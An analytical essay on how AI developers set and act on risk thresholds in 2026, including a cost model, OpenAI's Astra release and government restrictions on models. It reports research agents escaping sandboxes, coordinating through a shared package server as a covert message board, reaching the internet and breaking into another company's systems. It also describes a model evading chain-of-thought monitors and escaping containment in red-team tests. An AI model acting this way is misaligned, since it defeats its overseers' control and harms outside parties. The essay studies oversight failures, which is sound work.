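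The expected loss is *pL* if the developer releases the model without safeguards, *a* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* if it releases the model with them, and *h* if it halts. Safeguards are therefore worth adding when *p* exceeds *a*/(*sL*), and halting is better than safeguards when *p* exceeds (*h* − *a*)/((1 − *s*)*L*).

Suppose a model could cause a loss of 1,000. Safeguards cost 1 and remove 90% of the loss, while halting costs 40 and removes all of it. Safeguards are worth adding once the chance of the loss is above 0.11%, but halting is better than safeguards only above 39%. Between those thresholds, the developer should release the model with safeguards whether the chance is 1% or 30%, so knowing that the loss can't be ruled out is enough to make the decision.

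| Assumptions | Safeguards pay above | Halting beats safeguards above |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.11% | 39% |
| Safeguards really remove only 50% of the loss | 0.20% | 7.8% |
| The loss is ten times as large | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Three-quarters of the loss would happen anyway, through competitors' models | 0.44% | Never |

Overestimating how well the safeguards work hardly affects the decision to add them, but it can reverse the decision about halting. Suppose a developer puts the chance at 20% and trusts its safeguards to remove 90% of the loss. It releases because the expected cost is 21, compared with 40 for halting. If the safeguards remove only half the loss, the expected cost of release is 101, and the developer should have halted.

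Once a developer knows that its model is past the threshold, the decision whether to release it depends entirely on how good the safeguards are. In the original example, the safeguards would have to remove more than 96% of the loss to make release the better choice.

A halt doesn't always need strong evidence. If the loss is ten times as large and nothing else changes, a 4% chance of it is enough, so a developer that cannot rule out the danger may already have enough evidence to halt. But a more capable model is probably also worth more. If halting also means giving up ten times as much value, the required chance goes back up to about 40%.

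The last row of the table reflects much of the dispute over whether a developer should stop when others don't. A developer prevents less harm by halting if competitors' models would cause most of it anyway, and in this example no probability, however high, could justify halting. The probability needed to justify safeguards stays below half a percent. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic now estimates both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. A developer that looks only at the first estimate could conscientiously keep adding safeguards and never find a reason to halt.

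### What evaluation teams have practiced

Teams at these companies have had a good deal of practice recognizing that a model might be over the lower threshold. They have learned to activate safeguards without waiting for proof, which many organizations find hard. But they have had little need to find out how far above that threshold a model is, and activating safeguards can make the question seem less urgent.

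After Opus 4, for example, Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, as judged by automated tests. It reserved the expensive trials with human participants for weaker models, which might qualify for lighter safeguards, so it did not repeat the weapons-planning trial with Opus 4.6. This was a sensible way to spend money, because Opus 4.6 would get ASL-3 safeguards whatever the result. It also meant that Anthropic did its most careful testing when the result might let it use lighter safeguards.

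The teams have much more practice at measuring safeguards. Anthropic averaged more than 100 active bounty hunters a month after May 2025, and by February it knew of no public universal jailbreak for its protected models. It had been slower than it hoped to fix those testers reported privately. Evidence like this helps estimate *s*, as long as the safeguards are running.

Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. In February 2026, Anthropic described exemptions for up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company and for users of its government service, and said all other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users".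 The contractors were a small group compared with Claude's public users, so the gap may have added little risk. But it lowered the real value of *s*, and testing the classifiers by attacking them would not have revealed it.

Developers have also begun to make judgments at graver thresholds. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR, which independently assessed the public evidence, found that most of the case relied on slow human evaluations, possibly by fewer than ten experts in all, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. This is the right kind of practice, but a handful of expert opinions is weak evidence for distinguishing a 3% chance from a 30% one, and in the two-bar model a developer might halt at one and not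 the other.

Evidence from tests becomes weaker still if models can deliberately underperform without detection, as OpenAI found Astra could when instructed to evade its monitors.

### When the finding itself is expensive

An evaluator makes many small choices, such as which tests count, whom to consult and how to treat a score just over the threshold. When crossing the threshold could lead to a halt, even honest evaluators can lean toward finding that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky felt that pressure over ASL-4, and Williams and Freund list it among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy.

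The incentive to avoid such a finding is even stronger than in the two-bar model, where the developer bears the whole loss. A halt would reduce the company's own revenue, while most victims of a pandemic would be strangers to it. If the company gave weight to only a quarter of the loss, it would never choose to stop, just like a developer whose competitors would cause the other three-quarters anyway.

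Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 as an AI researcher shows how the standard of proof can shift. Anthropic had set research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the tasks did not rule this out. Anthropic also asked 16 technical employees whether there was an over 50% chance that three months' work on supporting tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. All of them said no, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

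Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous even though it had scored below a bar in biology, but treated Opus 4.6 as safe in AI research even though it had scored above a bar there. There were reasonable grounds for the difference. A score over 0.6 only removed one source of reassurance, and the employees named real weaknesses, such as the model's inability to manage a week of ambiguous work. Crossing the AI research capability threshold also wouldn't have required a pause. But the survey asked whether the model more likely than not had the capability, and a company can meet that standard much more easily than it can rule the capability out, since sixteen people who each thought there was a 30% chance would all have answered no.

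In an external review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its finding of "very low" risk from automated research. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, found significant problems with the rigor of the argument and with how Anthropic interpreted its evidence. Anthropic had therefore accepted an argument for very low risk that a well-informed outside reviewer found inadequate, though the weakness of that argument does not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

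A company can also avoid a burdensome finding by redrawing the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, predicted that if a frontier developer's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He pointed out that the threshold for new biological weapons now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and he worried about other routes to the same harm. He also expected that a developer would treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically was not. He thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions had seemed good so far. If he is right, the companies are using their own judgment to decide much of what fixed thresholds were supposed to decide, and nobody has yet seen how that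 judgment holds up when the right decision is to stop.

Anthropic's own remedy was to stop tying the finding to a pause, so that the company would lose less by making it. In August, it raised one risk estimate, for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from very low to low. That is consistent with greater candor, but its models had also become more capable since February. The drawback is that someone now has to decide separately whether the risk is high enough to stop.

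A developer could make that decision harder to manipulate by setting the threshold before it sees the results. Righetti recommends working out in advance which trial results would make safeguards necessary. To set a threshold for halting, the developer would also have to record how effective it assumes its safeguards are, and recalculate when it discovers a failure such as eleven months of unfiltered traffic.

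## The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the capacity argument. The company had already activated its High safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level its framework tied to a halt. But an earlier accident with a different model caused much of what followed, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier activations helped.

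### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of these models, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of what happened next.

Many copies of the model worked as agents on separate tasks, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet. But they could install software through Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted. On May 12 an agent left a file there asking other agents for help, and agents gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board. On May 26 an agent got Artifactory to send requests to the internet.

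A team inside OpenAI noticed both kinds of behavior in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next stage did not understand how significant it was. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working. Security staff closed a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

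This resembles NASA's experience with the shuttle seals more closely than anything in OpenAI's release process does. Staff found damage, repaired what they could see and carried on without recognizing a deeper fault.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flawed software to retrieve a hidden string. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On July 10, one found exposed passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown flaws to break into its production systems. They also got into four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July.

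Most of the agents already had the hidden strings by then. They kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got the strings. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, almost eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

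OpenAI later estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors with the incident in mind.

The accident counts against the capacity argument because OpenAI had foreseen the danger. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with High cyber capability might get around sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. At that level, the framework required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, but five months later it still was not monitoring the tests in which it had deliberately switched off the usual filters. It may not have counted such tests as large-scale deployment,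 in which case it followed the rule, but the rule had a gap that left these tests uncovered.

The same version of the framework prioritized continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards over "safety drills". Such attacks can expose a weak sandbox, but a drill also tests whether people pass a warning to someone who can act on it. OpenAI named slow escalation as one cause of the accident.

### What OpenAI stopped

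Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon introduced a more restricted way to run code, and staff then decided case by case which jobs could resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

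Astra had no part in the incident. On the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The next day, OpenAI announced this conclusion and a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. The company told the US government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

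OpenAI therefore had several pauses running at once, and they ended at different times.

| What stopped | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with possible internet access | The incident | Job by job, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The incident | After two weeks |
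| Work with Astra below the new security bar | The August 7 finding | As each job met the bar; a significant number had not by August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both | August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Both | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about its reasons. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. In September it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the incident and that it had used the time to harden its training infrastructure. The first stops came before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra. Work on customer products continued throughout.

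### A monitor that can stop a training run

On August 18, OpenAI described the monitoring it now required whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or tested with tools. For Astra, the monitoring covered all tool use.

The system's small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorized access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

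Under this rule, the team has to show that nothing is wrong to continue training, whereas normally someone who wants to interrupt an expensive training run has to show that something is. Anthropic's rule for activating ASL-3 placed the burden of proof similarly, but failing to meet it led to more safeguards rather than a stop to training.

An hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That is much better than eight weeks, but agents can still do a lot in that time.

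OpenAI said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, with large variations between jobs. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller because only some of it is monitored. If half of a training run's computation went into generating the monitored text and actions, for example, the monitor would add about 10% to the run. That is still much more than the 1% or so that Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers add, and researchers need the extra computation for work that doesn't earn money yet.

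### From finding to release

On August 26, OpenAI published its report on the accident and called it a "warning shot". The largest training run was still on hold, and the company restarted it two days later with new security requirements in place.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model scored perfectly on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

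This is strong evidence of danger, but it doesn't clearly meet the threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were too few. It deserves credit for choosing the graver finding, since companies are under pressure to do the opposite. But by September 1, that finding was much less disruptive to OpenAI's plans than it would have been in early August, because the new safeguards existed, the big run had restarted and the release was two days away.

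OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to more security professionals through a program called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a model with tighter restrictions, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If the monitor flags an action as unauthorized, ChatGPT users may have to review it before Astra continues, but in software that calls the model directly, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities.

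The case for release depended partly on Astra behaving better than its predecessor. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the accident, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting tempting targets around them. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The difference is impressive, but OpenAI had just suffered this failure and so had more reason to train against it than any other. In a September 9 revision of the system card, OpenAI clarified how the test related to Astra's training and added that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

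Astra is also harder to monitor. In its release-day summary, OpenAI reported that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI cautioned that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to hide. But reading the chain of thought is one of the main safeguards OpenAI added after the accident, and the company released Astra even though that safeguard works less well on it.

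*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra belongs at Critical but finds some of OpenAI's claims about alignment unjustified. The reviewer thinks some of the behavior OpenAI counts as improvement may be a warning sign, because a model that has learned to recognize tests would also avoid planted targets.

### What OpenAI reused and what it had to build

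The table below separates what OpenAI already had from what it added between the accident and the release.

| Part of the response | Already in place | Added in July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that Astra might be Critical | Capability tests, expert review and the practice of acting when a level cannot be ruled out | First use of that process at Critical |
| Defenses against misuse | Classifiers and a collection of known jailbreaks | Stronger refusals in the model and wider monitoring of risky accounts |
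| Access for security professionals | A trusted-access program | A first stage limited to a small group of testers |
| Monitoring inside the company | Monitors on many training runs and most coding agents | Coverage of all relevant tool use, staged investigation and the 30-minute rule |
| Containment | Sandboxes, some without internet access | Stronger isolation, fewer shared services and continuous simulated attacks |
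| Clearance for internal use | Safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Alignment tests that can block internal use, then a period of restricted use |
| Monitoring customers' agents for unauthorized actions | Misuse classifiers and automatic review of some actions | A separate system modeled on the internal one |
| Stopping development | A written clause that OpenAI had never used | Pauses by type of work, and rules on who can stop or restart a run |

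OpenAI reused the most from earlier activations when preparing to release a model. For containing models and stopping work, it built most of what it needed within about six weeks of the accident. This roughly fits the objection that early activations give developers practice in the wrong things, since OpenAI's had prepared it for misuse by customers and the new danger came from its own laboratory.

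A defender of the capacity argument could reply that the new monitor works in stages, much like the old misuse defenses, and relies on a kind of classifier that OpenAI had already used for GPT-5.6. A company that had never built such a system would probably have needed more than a few weeks. This seems right to me about the engineering, but it doesn't explain why the monitor was missing.

Skills also transferred in the other direction, as OpenAI's experience of running Astra internally shaped the monitoring it gave customers. A few weeks of cautious internal use contributed something to that monitoring that more than a year of releases under High safeguards had not.

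### Whether the halt clause applied

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was still in force when OpenAI made its decisions about Astra. On August 18 the company said it would revise the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as mostly dating from 2023. OpenAI's announcement of the Critical finding two weeks later still linked to the April 2025 version.

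That version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it didn't. The appendix describes safeguards for High models only. None of OpenAI's August and September announcements about Astra includes a general Critical standard that an outsider could check a model against. The closest is a September 1 passage stating that safeguards must stop malicious users from launching serious cyberattacks and quickly contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI then described what it had done for Astra on both counts.

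The clause does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so an internal document would satisfy it. Whether the company complied therefore depends on when the clause took effect.

If it took effect on August 7, all development of Astra should have stopped until a standard existed. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, but it had treated earlier models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, a practice it describes in its Frontier Governance Framework. Some development of Astra continued. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" its stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had a sufficient standard almost from the start or continued some development without one.

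Suppose the requirement to halt took effect only on September 1, with the formal finding. By then, OpenAI could say that it had already specified the safeguards and put them in place, so it had no need to halt. Preparing early is reasonable, and under the framework, staff should start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But a developer can also avoid the halt altogether by delaying the finding until the safeguards are ready.

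OpenAI's announcements do not mention the halt clause. They cite the framework's other requirement for Critical models, that safeguards minimize the risk during development as well as before release. Axios reported on August 7 that the framework required OpenAI to "slow down development", which is weaker than the framework's actual wording. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, but that framework's section on safety measures lets development continue as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. This describes what OpenAI did with Astra better than the halt clause does.

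OpenAI probably applied the clause in part and then treated it as satisfied. It would be unfair to say the company bypassed it, because a lot of work did stop. But OpenAI has not shown that it met the clause, and it could easily have published the standard, or at least a summary of it.

### Two readings of a partial halt

On the favorable reading, practice made the partial halt possible. OpenAI went from test results to a public announcement and a pause within days. It already had a written threshold and a process it had used many times, so it did not have to argue about what Critical meant or who should assess the model. It could separate work that was safe enough to continue from work that was not, which is harder than stopping everything but much easier to sustain. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It also accepted what it called "great cost and delays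 to frontier research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented this as keeping a promise. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

The unfavorable reading is that OpenAI reached a level at which it was meant to halt, and instead released another model with safeguards. Less than four weeks passed between the August 7 announcement and the launch. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI would eventually release the model, though it had not finished testing Astra's abilities or the safeguards. The company therefore seems never to have seriously considered withholding Astra. An organization used to finding conditions for going ahead would act this way, and might sincerely believe it was being cautious.

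The two readings agree on most of the facts, and both can be partly right. They differ on how much credit the earlier activations deserve for OpenAI's pauses. I don't think they deserve much. The first pauses followed an accident, and so did many of the security standards that OpenAI applied to Astra. In its system card, OpenAI says it introduced strict controls on training and tests after the Hugging Face incident, then strengthened them when it learned what Astra might be able to do. Without the accident, OpenAI would have reached August 7 with a clause requiring it to halt, but no published standard for starting again and no monitoring on many of its riskiest tests. It might have developed these anyway. But OpenAI had already had five months since activating safeguards at High to notice they were missing, and it was a break-in at another company that exposed the gap.

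The unfavorable reading also has a weakness, because it assumes that releasing Astra was wrong. Under the two-bar model, a developer that knows its model is past a threshold should decide whether to release it based on the strength of its safeguards. If Astra's safeguards were good enough, releasing it was correct, and a longer halt would have deprived defenders of a useful tool while other developers caught up. Had the safeguards failed their tests, OpenAI would have faced a much harder choice. The case shows that the company could delay a release it intended to make, but not whether the same people could have canceled it.

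### The autumn: more rules for stopping

After the launch, OpenAI kept working on the side it had practiced less. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

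*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the details. The training team would write the case, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. A colleague from outside that team would then write a dissenting report on the case's weaknesses, and the team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. If someone found a new flaw that undermined the case, OpenAI would follow a prepared plan to pause every run that relied on it. The senior leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

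These guidelines directly address several of the summer's failures. In May, a team saw the warning signs, but the people who later needed that information did not understand it. A dissenting report and a required answer would make that less likely. The automatic pause matters even more, because a tired engineer would no longer have to decide in the middle of the night whether to interrupt a very expensive run. But these are only guidelines, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice. A senior reviewer with a veto may also never feel able to use it.

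OpenAI may have paused training again within weeks of restarting. On September 29, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported, in a single sentence, that the company had just paused training of its newest models as reports of unexpected behavior by AI agents increased. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which ends with the company resuming frontier training with stronger defenses. If the report is right, it is some of the best evidence for the capacity argument, because a second pause so soon would suggest that the first had made stopping easier. However, the lesson would have come from practice in halting training rather than in releasing a model.

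The October post also describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between isolated tasks, much as the agents had done in the summer. A deliberate test is a far better way to learn this, but the results also suggest that the containment OpenAI had relied on when it restarted its largest run in August needed more work.

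On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. By then, the company was training its models in offline environments. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. In August, staff had half an hour to decide whether to give such an order, so most of the delay now comes from noticing a problem and judging how serious it is.

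OpenAI now wants other developers to accept similar checks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, an area where Astra did worse than its predecessor. It has not yet proposed where to set the threshold or what developers would have to do to pass.

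## Who can withhold or withdraw a model

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to offer a finished model to the general public. In June the US government made the company switch off two other models, one of which the public had been using for three days, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A developer may have to withhold or withdraw a model at a graver threshold, so it matters who made each of these decisions and why.

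### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws. By April 7, when Anthropic announced it, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

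Anthropic therefore gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud division offered it to organizations on an allow-list, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that priority went to companies and open-source maintainers whose software the internet depends on. Anthropic did not plan to release this model generally, but WaveSpeedAI quotes a statement that its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

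Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a more restricted version of Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company kept the same limit on Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic has withheld its least restricted models from the public for months while selling versions with more safeguards.

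This is the best evidence so far that a developer can hold back a finished model on its own initiative. Anthropic acted before the summer's accidents and the government's intervention. It is less clear that Anthropic had learned to do so from earlier activations. It had activated ASL-3 because of biological weapons, whereas the danger here was hacking. The most obvious experience it could reuse was in vetting customers, which it had needed to do when granting exemptions from the classifiers.

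The decision was also easier than the one a graver threshold might require. Anthropic could still sell its other models, its partners got something valuable, and it expected to sell models of this class eventually. A company that had to withhold a model from everyone, with no prospect of release, would have none of these advantages.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign-born employees. Anthropic responded late that day by disabling both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

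The government was worried about a jailbreak, posted on X two days earlier, that supposedly got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic examined the technique and found that it exposed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". The company publicly disagreed with the order, and by June 15 it had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to safeguards that Anthropic had added. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic began restoring access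 on July 1, though for Mythos 5 it mentioned only a set of US organizations.

The withdrawal shows that a developer can take a model away from its customers within hours. It is much weaker evidence about whether the developer would choose to. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised to replace a deployed model with a weaker one if it could not adequately protect the original, but in June it did not think the model needed withdrawing. It usually responds to a jailbreak by retraining the classifiers, and it tends to discount attacks that reveal only what other tools can already find. If Anthropic was right about this jailbreak, its own procedures would have led to a patch.

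They may still have helped to end the episode, because a company that can change its safeguards quickly can offer those changes to a worried government. In this case, that skill would have shortened the withdrawal, not caused it.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

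OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It is unclear how much control the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved the participants, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). It was voluntary in a narrow sense, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline.

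Sam Altman told staff that complying was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, one person familiar with the matter told The Information. The government gave its approval on July 7, and OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

Release reviews do not cover a company's internal tests, so they can miss dangers that arise there. On July 10, the day after the broad release, an agent running on one of OpenAI's unreleased research models found the passwords that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials had spent two weeks deciding who could use a new product, but the more immediate danger came from a test inside the company.

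### Who made each decision

| Model | Who decided | Trigger | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | From April 7, with no plan for general release | Anthropic released Fable 5, a guarded model of the same class, on June 9 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | A published jailbreak of Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards |
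| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Officials' security concerns | June 26 to July 9 | The government approved a broad release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident | August 7 to September 3 | OpenAI released it with safeguards and limited its strongest cyber abilities |

Only Astra's delay followed directly from a threshold in a safety framework, and OpenAI had prepared for it largely in response to an accident. The government imposed or requested two of the other restrictions. The remaining restriction, on Mythos Preview, involved neither the activation of a new safety level nor an outside order.

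In every case, the developer later released the model or a related one with safeguards. This could mean that the safeguards were good enough each time. It also means that nobody at either company has yet had to tell customers, investors and colleagues that a certain kind of model will stay off the market indefinitely.

Anthropic's training pauses also began with incidents. In mid-August, Axios reported that the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. By September 1, Anthropic had disclosed its own pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped work in some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

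A delay that Anthropic announced in November is more encouraging. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision. This is the right order for a graver threshold, where protections have to exist before the model does. The delay also somewhat weakens Holden Karnofsky's doubts about pausing alone, although six weeks is far shorter than the years he had in mind.

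### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Someone inside a company usually has to raise the alarm before its leaders can stop anything. OpenAI had named slow escalation as one cause of the Hugging Face accident, and on September 28 it proposed that a colleague write a dissenting report on every major training run. That week, news broke that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff.

Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the accident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives their accounts of what OpenAI told them:

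- Korbak said he heard, verbally and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their joint letter added that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

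OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

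Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company that guards dangerous models needs strict rules about information, and someone can care about safety and still break them. OpenAI may also have good legal or personal reasons for withholding the details.

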